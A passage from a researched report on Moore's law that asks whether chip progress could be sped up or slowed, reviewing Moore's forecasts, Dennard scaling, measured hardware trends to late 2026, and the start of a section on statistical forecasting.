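# Moore's Law as a Test of Whether Hardware Progress Can Be Sped Up or Slowed Down

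## What Moore's law says and what would count as robustness

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, put that interval at one year in 1965 and then revised it to two. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page for the law's fiftieth anniversary, Intel's first microprocessor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors and an Nvidia chip of 2015 had 8 billion. That is growth of 41 percent a year, or a doubling about every two years for 44 years. Because the trend lasted so long, many people came to treat it almost as a law of nature, and forecasts of computing and AI often simply extend it. But the smooth trend is weaker evidence than it seems about whether anyone could change its pace, either by spending more on chips or by holding the industry back.

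A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two others. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Moore counted every component, including resistors, but most later versions of the law cover only transistors.

Chips are made in factories called fabs, and they start out as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Wafers were about an inch across in 1965 and now usually measure 300 millimeters. Ted Hoff, an engineer who used Moore's law to judge how complex an early processor could be, describes clean rooms where filtered air flows smoothly from ceiling to floor to avoid stirring up dust, and workers wear clothing that sheds no lint. The fab prints circuits on the wafer with light, a process called lithography, which Brooks compares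 in *The End of Moore's Law* to printing many letters on a page at once. Light falls on the wafer in a precise pattern, chemical steps add or etch away material to match, and the fab repeats this layer by layer. Then it cuts the wafer into dice, one chip to each die. The share of dice that work is the yield.

Because transistors are printed, a fab spends roughly the same on a wafer however many the pattern holds, so the way to make a transistor cheaper is to make it smaller. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, put the price of finished silicon at about a billion dollars an acre and said it had stayed near that level for his whole career, while the industry learned to build more on each acre. To fit twice as many transistors on the same area, engineers must shrink each side of a transistor to about 71 percent of its old length (0.71 × 0.71 is about one half). A generation of manufacturing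 technology that brings such a shrink is called a node and is named for a length in nanometers (billionths of a meter). The names used to refer to something measurable. When the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expected a feature size of 100 nanometers by 2003, they meant half the spacing between neighboring metal lines. The number in a current node's name doesn't match any length on the chip.

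### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him to look ten years ahead. Integrated circuits were then mostly a military product, and they cost more than the same circuits wired from separate parts. Critics also expected hopelessly low yields. Moore later recalled that only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked, and critics multiplied those odds for each transistor in a circuit. At 20 percent, a circuit of eight transistors would work about three times in a million.

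*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) reported that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of single devices. When a chip has very few components, each one bears a large share of the cost of the silicon and the package. Adding components at first lowers the cost per component almost in inverse proportion to their number. But every added component is another chance for a defect that ruins the whole chip, so past some point the falling yield outweighs the saving. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve, and the best number of components is the one at its minimum.

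A simple model, which Moore did not write down, shows how the minimum moves. Let a chip cost C to make, good or bad, and let it hold N components. If the average chip has N/D fatal defects, scattered at random, then the yield is e^(−N/D) and each working component costs

C × e^(N/D) / N.

This is lowest when N equals D. As a fab learns to make fewer defects, D rises, so the best chip has more components and each of them costs less. Moore put the minimum at 50 components in 1965 and expected about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. (A thousand components at a tenth of the price add up to twice the cost of the old fifty, so he was allowing for a dearer chip.)

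The number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore extended that rate for a decade. Ten doublings would take a chip from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. The evidence was thin. Brooks counts four real data points, for 1962 to 1965, plus a single transistor from 1959. Moore did check that 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch with the tolerances engineers already had, and he thought yields could rise as high as was "economically justified" without any fundamental research. So even in its first form, the forecast depended on somebody finding the engineering worth paying for.

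The prediction was about right. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. The number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mainly removing wasted space from the layout. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because Intel was already working on a type of memory, the charge-coupled device, that packed its parts about as tightly as possible.

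The two-year figure follows from this. Sixteen doublings had taken sixteen years. Bigger chips and finer lines had supplied a little over nine of them, or one every 1.7 years or so, and cleverness had supplied the rest. Moore later said that he had rounded cleverness's share up to half, which gives a doubling every two years. He expected the change only around 1980, because Intel was developing denser charge-coupled memories. But those memories lost bits to stray radiation from their own packaging, Intel gave up on them, and the pace dropped at once. The doubling time had doubled within ten years of the first forecast, although nobody had tried to slow progress.

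The popular version of Moore's law gives a doubling time of 18 months. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* traces this figure to David House, an Intel executive, around 1975, and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. In the interview *Gordon E. Moore* (Gibbs, 1997), Moore said, "I never said 18 months." The difference compounds, so over ten years a count that doubles every 12 months grows by a factor of about 1,000, compared with about 100 for 18 months and 32 for 24 months. *More on Moore's Law*, Brenner's letter to *Physics Today*, points out an article whose caption gave a factor of four every three years, which is the 18-month rate, under a plot of Intel processors that doubled about every 26 months. A claim that the law "held" means little unless it specifies which version is meant and whether that version includes price. Intel's current wording, in its *Press Kit*, includes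 price by saying that transistors double every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

### Dennard scaling

More transistors on a chip would have been much less useful if each had kept giving off as much heat as before. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how to shrink a transistor so that it gives off less heat. Their method divides all the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by some factor κ, and multiplies by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms added to silicon to control how it conducts. The electric field inside the device then stays the same, and the current falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ². The area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area doesn't change. Each circuit also switches κ times faster, since it has less charge to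 move.

The group built transistors at κ = 5, with channels about one micrometer long instead of five, and their measured behavior closely matched that of the originals once the group rescaled voltage and current by five. At that factor, 25 circuits fit where one did before, each five times as fast and using a twenty-fifth of the power. Under this rule, called Dennard scaling, smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so chips can run faster without getting hotter. Dennard and colleagues also found one property that did not scale, the way current trails off when a transistor is nominally off, and they warned that it would cause problems for some memory designs.

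Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because the heat would eventually have melted the chip. That is fair for the early decades, but transistor counts kept climbing after Dennard scaling failed. Number, cost, speed and power had improved together for so long that people called all of these improvements Moore's law. They can also change separately, so an attempt to change the pace of progress might affect one without affecting the others.

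### Persistence and resistance

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) considers whether governments could delay the emulation of human brains on computers by regulating chip fabs. By his count, Moore's law had held reliably for more than 60 years and had at times sped up, so on the face of it, it would seem hard to slow down or reverse.

Gwern then objects to his own argument. In those 60 years nobody had seriously tried to slow Moore's law, and any attempt would have used ordinary commercial methods, which allow for little coercion. The countries that mattered, such as the United States, Japan and Taiwan, had seen no major war on their own territory. Governments had mostly helped, with research subsidies that began as a way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. It would count as evidence of robustness if the trend had survived a nuclear war or the kind of legal assault that file-sharing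 networks faced, but it had been through neither.

A trend's persistence when nobody interferes with it is different from its resistance to interference. Until someone seriously tries to change it, a trend that could withstand any interference looks the same as one that would end at the first serious attempt. The sixty years for which Moore's law has held are therefore weak evidence of which kind of trend it is.

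The industry's past shocks provide a little evidence about robustness, even if nobody was deliberately trying to slow progress. Moore's 2006 charts show bumps in the industry's revenue but none in the number of transistors it shipped. His 1997 interview helps explain why. He recalls slumps in memory chips around 1981, 1984–85 and 1991–92, and another under way as he spoke, with prices down 80 percent in a year. Makers had already spent their money on plants and engineers, so they kept the plants running and sold the chips for what they could get. Progress evidently withstood a bad year or two of sales. But total output doesn't measure how advanced the best available technology was, and a price slump is a mild disruption compared with a ban.

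Gwern also points to technologies that rulers did suppress: Ming China gave up its great ocean expeditions, and Tokugawa Japan turned against firearms. But each case involved only one country, and ships and guns went on improving in Europe. Similarly, a firm or a country can fall years behind in chips while the frontier, the best technology in volume production anywhere in the world, moves on at its usual speed. Moore thought that falling behind was "competitively catastrophic" for a chip company, since its products then cost more and do less, which helps its rivals. This protects the frontier less when there are fewer rivals, because one company's trouble can then affect the whole world. Gwern cites a count of 20 manufacturers at the old 130-nanometer node and just five at 22/20 nanometers.

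How long an effect lasts also matters. Suppose transistor counts double every two years, then progress stops for one year and resumes at the old rate. This causes a level shift, in which chips permanently have 29 percent fewer transistors than the old trend would have given them and remain one year behind it. If the doubling time instead lengthens permanently from two years to three, the result is a slope change. After three years the shortfall is again 29 percent, so an observer could not yet tell the two cases apart. After twelve years chips have a quarter of the transistors on the old trend and are four years behind it, and the delay is still growing. Distinguishing the two cases therefore takes years of data after a disturbance. A third possibility is that the industry catches up and returns to its old trend, which would be the best evidence of resistance.

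### Three hypotheses

Some people think that progress in chips follows its own course. Kevin Kelly makes the fullest case in The Technium's *Was Moore’s Law Inevitable?*. Such trends often begin before anyone notices them, so belief in the trend cannot have started it. The density of magnetic storage was growing exponentially from 1956, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil traced computing speed per dollar back to about 1900, through mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes. Kelly adds that investors would love solar panels to improve like chips, and wishing has not made it so. (That example has aged badly, since the price of solar panels has in fact fallen exponentially over the long run.)

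Kelly holds, however, that only the direction of progress is inevitable, not its pace. He cites IBM, which improved the density of its disk drives by about 25 percent a year for decades, then raised its target to 60 percent in about 1990 when smaller rivals began to catch up. He does not defend the strict version of the hypothesis, in which neither money nor law makes much difference to the pace.

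The coordination hypothesis starts from the fact that no company makes a chip alone. Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed his law as a tool for driving innovation and selling chips. Intel could keep to it only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his associates promoted it throughout the industry. They also helped to set up the roadmaps, the published schedules of what each node must achieve and when, so that every company knew how fast to go. Moore called the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who named the law, said it was "about human belief". If they are right, companies spend more to stay on schedule when a step gets harder, so small disturbances don't change the pace. A large one might break the schedule itself, which would end the regularity.

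Under the effort hypothesis, progress depends on how much research the industry does, and research depends on sales. On this view, the line is straight because spending grew steadily enough to offset the growing difficulty. Gwern's essay gives a simple version of the argument. If all research ended, engineers could still find some savings in existing fabs, but those savings would soon run out. The table shows what the strict form of each hypothesis predicts for the frontier.

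| The push | Own course | Coordination | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| More research money | Almost no change | Little change unless the schedule moves too | Faster progress, with diminishing returns |
| A lasting fall in funding or sales | Almost no change | No change at first, then a general slip once key suppliers miss their dates | A lower slope for as long as the fall lasts |
| Loss of one leading company | Rivals carry on | A delay if the others depended on it | A slowdown in proportion to the research lost |
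| A new target date | No change | The pace follows the target, within what engineers can do | No change unless spending follows |

Each hypothesis can be partly true, and ordinary industry data will not easily distinguish between them. Moore said in 1997 that work his engineers used to do "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs, and that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research that year, up from $1.9 billion the year before. Spending rose while progress held steady. Under the effort hypothesis, the extra money kept progress steady. Under the coordination hypothesis, companies spent whatever the schedule required. If progress follows its own course, much of the extra money made no difference. Disturbances from outside the industry, such as an export ban or a flooded factory, are more informative because nobody in the industry chose them in response to how hard the engineering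 had become.

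## Measurements: which hardware trends held and which broke

People use the name Moore's law for several trends, and by late 2026 only some of them still held. The number of transistors in the largest processors still doubles about every two years, and the amount of computing a dollar buys in AI chips has lately grown by about 50% a year. But clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, the memory cells inside processors have barely shrunk in recent manufacturing generations, and engineers disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. The breaks came where the engineering got harder, not from any attempt to slow the industry down, and after each one companies relied more on other kinds of improvement.

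| Trend | Pace in its best years | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | Doubling about every 2 years, 1971–2015 | About the same to 2024, counting two dies as one processor |
| Time between nodes | 2 years, mid-1990s to 2014 (3 years before that) | 2 to 3 years |
| Logic density | Twofold per node in theory, 1.6-fold at Intel | Nearly 20% for the node due in 2028 |
| Clock speed | Fast growth until 2003–04 | Roughly flat |
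| Area of a memory cell | Halving about every 2 years, 1998–2010 | Little or no change in recent nodes |
| Cost per transistor | Down 20–30% a year until about 2012 | In dispute |
| Energy efficiency | Up 68% a year in theory, under Dennard scaling | Up 40% a year for leading AI chips |
| Computing per dollar | Up 78% a year, by one estimate | Up 49% a year for AI chips, 2023–2025 |

### Transistor counts, nodes and density

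Growth in transistor count has held up best. The Nvidia chip of 2015 had 8 billion transistors, and Nvidia lists 208 billion for its 2024 Blackwell processor, a doubling every 1.9 years. But a Blackwell processor is two dies in one package, joined by a link so fast that software treats them as one. Counting a single die gives a doubling every 2.4 years. Adding a second die raises the count without making any transistor smaller or cheaper, so the total is now a poorer measure of progress in chip manufacturing than it used to be.

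According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017), the industry introduced a new node about every three years from the 1970s until the mid-1990s. New generations of memory chips also came out every three years, each with four times as many bits as the last. The number of bits per chip therefore doubled every 18 months, the rate many people know as Moore's law.

In the mid-1990s the interval fell to two years, after an American research consortium set out to shorten it. Industry roadmaps first dated the change to 1995 and later to 1998. The two-year cycle lasted until 2014, when Intel introduced its 14-nanometer node. When Flamm wrote, Intel did not expect to ship processors from its next node before late 2018, about four years after the 14-nanometer node. Intel had built its marketing around the two-year cycle but formally abandoned it in its 2016 annual report.

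Node names do not compare well between companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, was producing a "10-nanometer" node for Apple in early 2017, but the industry widely regarded it as only half a step beyond Intel's 14-nanometer node. Going by the names, the frontier has since advanced to a new node every two to three years. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* reproduces a table from imec, a Belgian chip research institute, that puts the 7-nanometer node in 2018, 5 in 2020, 3 in 2023 and 2 in 2025.

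Each node has brought less improvement, so a new node name every two or three years is weak evidence of steady progress. Even in the good years, transistor area shrank by less than the textbook half. Intel's figures for 2002 to 2012 show the average area per transistor shrinking by 38 percent at each node, which raises density by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. Flamm attributes this to increasingly complex wiring between transistors, which took up room that the smaller transistors had freed.

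SRAM, the fast memory where processors keep the data they use most, has done worse. It usually takes six transistors to store one bit. The area of an SRAM cell appears to have halved every two years from 1998 to 2010, which fits the node cycle of the time and amounts to a factor of 64. Mujtaba writes that it halved every year, but that would be a factor of about 4,000 and is surely not what imec meant. The shrinking then slowed. In imec's table, a cell takes up 0.023 to 0.025 square micrometers at the 7-nanometer node of 2018 and is no smaller at the 3-nanometer node of 2023.

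SRAM density matters because this memory fills much of a modern processor. Suppose logic and SRAM each take up half of a die, and a new node raises logic density by 60 percent but leaves SRAM density unchanged. The same design then needs 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81 of its old area, so the chip shrinks by only 19 percent.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, rose quickly until 2003 or 2004 and then stalled because Dennard scaling had failed. Dennard scaling works only while designers can keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrink, and in the early 2000s the voltage stopped falling at around one volt.

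The obstacle was leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor switches slowly. But a transistor below its threshold is not completely off. Some electrons have enough thermal energy to get across anyway, and the current that they carry depends on the threshold voltage V_t roughly as

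I_off ∝ 10^(−V_t/S).

At room temperature, the subthreshold swing S of a conventional transistor cannot be less than about 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current. At that limit, lowering the threshold voltage by 60 millivolts increases leakage tenfold, and lowering it by 120 millivolts increases leakage a hundredfold. Shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce S, because S depends on temperature. Dennard and colleagues had identified S in 1974 as the property that did not scale. This hardly mattered while thresholds were high and chips had a few thousand transistors. By 2004, chips had more than a hundred million, and leakage was a serious part of their power use.

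With voltage fixed, shrinking transistors raises the power used per unit of chip area. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. Shrinking the transistor by a factor of κ divides C by κ. If V also falls by κ while f rises by κ, the result is Dennard's rule. If V stays the same and f still rises by κ, each transistor uses as much power as before, and power per unit of area grows by a factor of κ², doubling with every full node. Even at a constant clock speed, it grows by a factor of κ, or about 40 percent per node.

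As a result, according to Flamm, chips became too hot to run faster without expensive cooling. Until shortly before he wrote, Intel's fastest processor ran at 4 gigahertz. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 in a mainframe with advanced cooling, but its next processors were slower. Intel and its rivals had strong commercial reasons to keep raising clock speeds and plenty of money to spend on it, so this break is good evidence that physical limits can stop a trend no matter how much companies spend.

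The transistors themselves kept getting smaller and cheaper for some years, and designers found another use for them. They put several processors, called cores, on one chip and ran them at moderate speed. The trouble with this is that software has to divide its work among the cores, and much software can't. If a fraction s of a job has to run one step after another, then n cores speed it up by at most

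1 / (s + (1 − s)/n),

a result known as Amdahl's law. When a tenth of the job is sequential, 16 cores make it 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

The slowdown was visible in the speed of the processors people bought. Flamm tracked the scores of Intel desktop processors on a standard set of single-task programs. On programs that mostly use whole numbers, speed grew by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, about a third a year from 2000 to 2004, and 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Heat also became a problem again for chips with many cores. Researchers projected that by 2018 up to half of a chip's cores might have to stay switched off at any moment to prevent overheating, an effect they called dark silicon.

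Chipmakers have reduced leakage by changing the transistor's shape. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes how, from around the 14-nanometer node, most of the industry turned the channel, which carries the current, into a raised fin so that the gate could wrap around three sides of it instead of lying on top. In the newest transistors, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each with the gate on all four sides. This gives the gate more control over the current and lets the chip run at a somewhat lower voltage.

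Energy efficiency has kept improving, though more slowly than Dennard's rule allowed. Under that rule, the energy of one switching event, C × V², falls by a factor of κ³, or 2.8, per node. On a two-year cycle, that is an improvement of 68 percent a year. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the recent pace for the best AI chips at a doubling every two years. Some of that gain comes from chip design and would have happened without a new node.

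### The cost of a transistor

A fab's cost per transistor depends on just two quantities. Suppose a fab spends P to process a wafer of area A, and a fraction y of that area yields working chips. If each transistor takes up an area a, the wafer holds yA/a working transistors. Dividing the cost by that number gives

cost per transistor = (P / yA) × a.

The first factor is the cost of processing an area of good silicon, and the second is the area a transistor occupies. Flamm uses this identity to explain why transistors got cheaper at such a steady rate. Each new node halved the area per transistor. Processing cost more at each new node, but yields improved and occasional moves to larger wafers sharply cut the cost per unit of area, so the first factor rose only slightly over the long run. If it had stayed constant, the cost per transistor would have halved with every node, a fall of 21 percent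 a year on a three-year cycle or 29 percent on a two-year cycle.

When Intel moved from the 130-nanometer node in 2002 to the 90-nanometer node in 2004, the cost of processing a square millimeter rose by 9 percent, but the area per transistor fell by 38 percent, according to figures Intel gave investors in 2015. The cost per transistor therefore fell by 32 percent (1.09 × 0.62 ≈ 0.68).

Transistor density can keep rising after the cost per transistor stops falling. A node that fits 60 percent more transistors into each square millimeter makes them cheaper only if the cost of processing that square millimeter rises by less than 60 percent. According to Intel's figures, that cost rose by 5 to 8 percent a year from 2002 to 2012 and then by 14 percent a year until 2014, when it was two and a half times its 2002 level. The industry had expected larger wafers to bring it down again, but they never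 came.

People have long disputed whether the crossing point has passed. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometer node in 2011. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* reports that the firm's estimated cost has risen since, and at the 3-nanometer node is back to a level last seen around 2005. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which buy chips from foundries (contract chipmakers), all complained publicly that their costs had stopped falling as they used to. A marketing director at Samsung, which runs a foundry, said in 2015 that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nanometers and would keep rising. Because of the costs, Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometer node and stayed with 28 nanometers for their graphics processors from 2011 to 2016.

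In Intel's 2015 figures, the cost per transistor fell by 38 percent from the 22-nanometer node to the 14-nanometer node. The cost of processing a square millimeter rose by 29 percent, but the area per transistor fell by about 52 percent. The resulting decline of 19 percent a year was the fastest since 2001 in these figures, and it came while other companies were reporting flat or rising costs.

Intel's version may not be reliable. In 2012 the company told investors that costs had fallen by around 30 percent a year in the early 2000s and by about 18 percent a year after 2007. In its 2015 chart, it lowered the earlier rates to between 12 and 18 percent, which made the latest node look like an acceleration. Flamm suspects that Intel had stopped dividing the area of real dies by the number of transistors on them and had switched to a theoretical area that leaves out the extra space needed for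 wiring. He also finds it odd that the area fell by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than measurements.

The two sides also measured different things. Intel reported what it spent to process silicon in its own fabs. The charts that showed rising costs probably included the fixed costs of a customer who brings one design to a foundry. The main fixed cost is the set of masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer. Flamm puts the price of a set at $450,000 to $700,000 at the 130-nanometer node and $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometers. Processing one wafer at 14 nanometers cost very roughly $6,000 to $10,000. At that node, a customer who orders 5,000 wafers pays $2,000 to $3,600 per wafer for masks, while one who orders 500 pays $20,000 to $36,000, several times the cost of processing the wafer. Meanwhile, the cost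 of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to about $270 million in 2014.

Intel was selling perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year, so it could spread its fixed costs thinly. It is quite possible that transistors were still getting cheaper for Intel while getting more expensive for a small customer. Since fixed costs matter so much, whether transistors get cheaper now depends on how many copies of a chip a customer wants, a factor that was not part of Moore's original curve.

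Price data are consistent with a real slowdown. Flamm's index of Intel's list prices, which adjusts for features such as speed and memory, fell by about 70 percent a year from 1998 to 2001 but by less than 3 percent a year from 2010 to 2014. In Korea, prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, were almost flat from 2011 to 2016 after decades of steep decline. Reduced competition could also explain the change in the processor index, since Intel dominated its market in those years, but it is harder to explain the memory prices that way.

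Intel's figures also don't cover the nodes since 2014, except for a forecast that transistors would be 41 percent cheaper at the next one, 10 nanometers. Intel took at least four years to get there, so that saving comes to 12 percent a year at best. On balance, the cost per transistor has fallen much more slowly since about 2012 than it did before, even by the more favorable figures, and it has probably risen for many customers.

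### What a dollar of AI computing buys

Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, depends on the cost of transistors, how well designers use them, and how much profit the seller takes.

In 2017, the fall in the price of computing seemed to have slowed sharply. Grace (2017), written for the research group AI Impacts, compared the theoretical speed and price of graphics processors (GPUs) using figures from Wikipedia, and checked them against a public collection of benchmark results. The amount of computing a dollar buys had been growing tenfold about every four years, or 78 percent a year, but now seemed to take twelve years to grow that much, or 21 percent a year. Grace called the finding tentative and the data a mess. Sources contradicted one another, and an error of a factor of three, invisible on a chart that covers fifty years, could swamp several years of recent progress.

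The earlier pace is the less certain part of that comparison. AI Impacts later put the long-run doubling time for ordinary processors at 2.3 years, according to a comparison in an earlier study by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes almost eight years instead of four, and the slowdown Grace found is much milder.

More recent data show faster progress, at least for AI chips. For 24 AI chip models, Epoch AI divided the total computing power sold each quarter by buyers' total spending, adjusted for inflation. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing two Nvidia chips over a longer period gives the same rate. The GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so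 performance per dollar rose 37-fold in nine years.

Computing per dollar grew only about 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Someone who measured the trend in mid-2024 would have reported a stall. A year or two of flat data is therefore weak evidence about the long-run growth rate, including whether an outside shock has changed it.

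The measured growth in price-performance also depends on which arithmetic is counted. Neural networks work well with numbers stored in fewer bits than most scientific programs need. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, so it leaves out what newer chips gain by working with shorter ones. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each. On that measure, a chip that handles 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit numbers scores the same for both. An AI developer who can use 4-bit numbers gets up to four times as many operations on top of the measured gain.

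Comparing the P100 with the GB300 also gives a rough split of the 200-fold gain. According to Nvidia's specifications, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on one die, and the GB300's processor has 208 billion on two.

- Packaging two dies as one processor accounts for a factor of 2.
- Denser and somewhat larger dies account for a factor of about 7.
- A factor of about 15 remains, and most of it must come from specialized design, because clock speeds have changed little.

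The main change in design was the tensor core, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once and does little else. The P100 had none. Gains from design and from low precision can't be separated cleanly, because the area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Halving the bits can therefore make room for more than twice as many multipliers, and that extra gain from low precision is counted under design. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* names the same causes and finds that performance per chip grew by 36 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic alone, with tensor cores and shorter number formats adding to that.

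Smaller transistors have mattered even less in the last few years. Nvidia's H100 and its newer, Blackwell-generation GB300 are both made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer process. Yet the GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 at its 2025 price. Almost all of that gain came from design, packaging and pricing.

These gains may not last as long as those from shrinking transistors did. Designers can go from 16 bits to 4 only once, and a chip already devoted almost entirely to matrix arithmetic has little else to remove. Moore made a similar point about clever layout in 1975.

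Computing per dollar also depends on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the GB300 in Epoch AI's data, partly because Google pays its suppliers close to production cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, computing per dollar would rise faster with no change in technology. All these figures also use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Constantin reports that the peak speed of processors grew 90,000-fold over twenty years, while the rate at which they could fetch data from memory grew only 30-fold. Chips therefore spend part of their time waiting for data, and the speed users get has improved less than the peak figures suggest.

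### Manufacturing in late 2026

TSMC's most advanced node in volume production is its 2-nanometer node, N2. 蕃新聞's *台積電 1.4 奈米製程將如期於 2028 年量產* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says volume production began in the last quarter of 2025. It also quotes TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, as saying that a node now takes five to seven years to go from concept to high-volume production. Because TSMC introduces a new node about every two and a half years, it has to work on two or three at once. With such long development times, a cut in research today might not affect the most advanced nodes for several years.

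The next full node is A14, named for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometers. TSMC plans trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026). *TSMC A14 Chips Mass Production by 2028* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, reports that A14 will offer 10 to 15 percent more speed or 25 to 30 percent less power than N2, with nearly 20 percent more logic in the same area. If every step were like this one, logic density would take about a decade to double. The power savings would raise energy efficiency by only 10 to 15 percent a year, so AI chips can keep improving their efficiency by 40 percent a year only if most of the gain comes from chip design.

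SRAM should start shrinking again. 凤凰网's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on a TSMC forum in Munich, lists A14's memory density as 48 megabits per square millimeter. That is 1.28 times the density of N2P, an improved version of N2, and would be a real but partial recovery from the stall.

TSMC expects to start making A16, the node before A14, in volume around the end of 2026. A16 is essentially N2P with the power lines moved to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. TSMC says this gives up to 10 percent more speed or 20 percent less power. The change requires extra design work and mainly helps large chips that use a lot of power, so the demand for it comes from AI.

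The report also mentions that wafer prices may rise by up to 20 percent in 2027. A14's logic density is only about 20 percent higher than N2's, so if an A14 wafer costs 20 percent more than an N2 wafer, customers will get denser chips but pay about the same for each logic transistor. The long-run decline in cost per transistor depended on density doubling, and a 20 percent gain leaves almost no room for more expensive processing.

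Imec's roadmap for later years, presented in May 2026, runs to 2041 and gives physical dimensions as well as node names. Logic is built from small standard blocks called cells. A cell's width depends on the distance between neighboring gates, which shrinks only from 48 nanometers at N2 to 39 at A3, the "0.3-nanometer" node. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that this distance stops shrinking at A10, in 2030. Cell height shrinks much more, from about 132 nanometers to about 50.

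Together these changes make a cell 3.2 times smaller by 2038. At that rate, density doubles roughly every seven years, compared with every two or three in the past. Most of the shrinkage comes from stacking one transistor on top of another in a design called the CFET, which imec expects from the A7 node in the early 2030s. The dates are uncertain. The table that Mujtaba reproduces puts A3 two years later, in 2040, and its years mark the end of development rather than the start of production.

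To go beyond this, imec expects chipmakers to stack whole layers of circuitry and use the most advanced node only for the layer that benefits from it. Stacking can keep a processor's transistor count rising for a long time. But stacking two finished dies leaves the cost per transistor about the same, because the stack contains two dies' worth of processed silicon. A CFET is more promising for reducing cost because its two transistors share one patch of wafer, but it saves money only if the added processing costs less than the area it frees.

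Progress in chip manufacturing has slowed during a boom. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that chipmakers cannot add capacity fast enough to meet demand, while improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" and massive research efforts bring only small gains. The boom is not yet a full test of whether more money and demand can sustain the old pace, because a node takes five to seven years to develop and most of the work behind today's chips began before the boom. Its effect on manufacturing may not be visible until around 2030.

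## Statistical tests: how well past trends predicted later costs

If a technology has been getting cheaper, the simplest forecast is that it will keep getting cheaper at the same rate. Tests on about fifty technologies show that this works fairly well, and that the likely size of the error is also predictable. For the price of a transistor ten years ahead, the forecast could be wrong by a factor of almost ten in either direction, equivalent to being four or five years early or late. The tests are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could change the pace. Production of these technologies grew about as steadily as their costs fell, so the data can't separate the effect of greater production from the effect of time.

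### A random walk with drift

The traditional way to fit Moore's law is to draw the best straight line through the logarithm of cost and treat each year's distance from the line as noise. This assumes that a bad year leaves no trace, since next year's cost should be back near the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest observed cost instead. Let y_t be the natural logarithm of what one unit of a technology costs in year t. Then

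y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock n_t is that year's deviation from the average change, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift because the shocks accumulate and the cost does not tend to return to a trend line.

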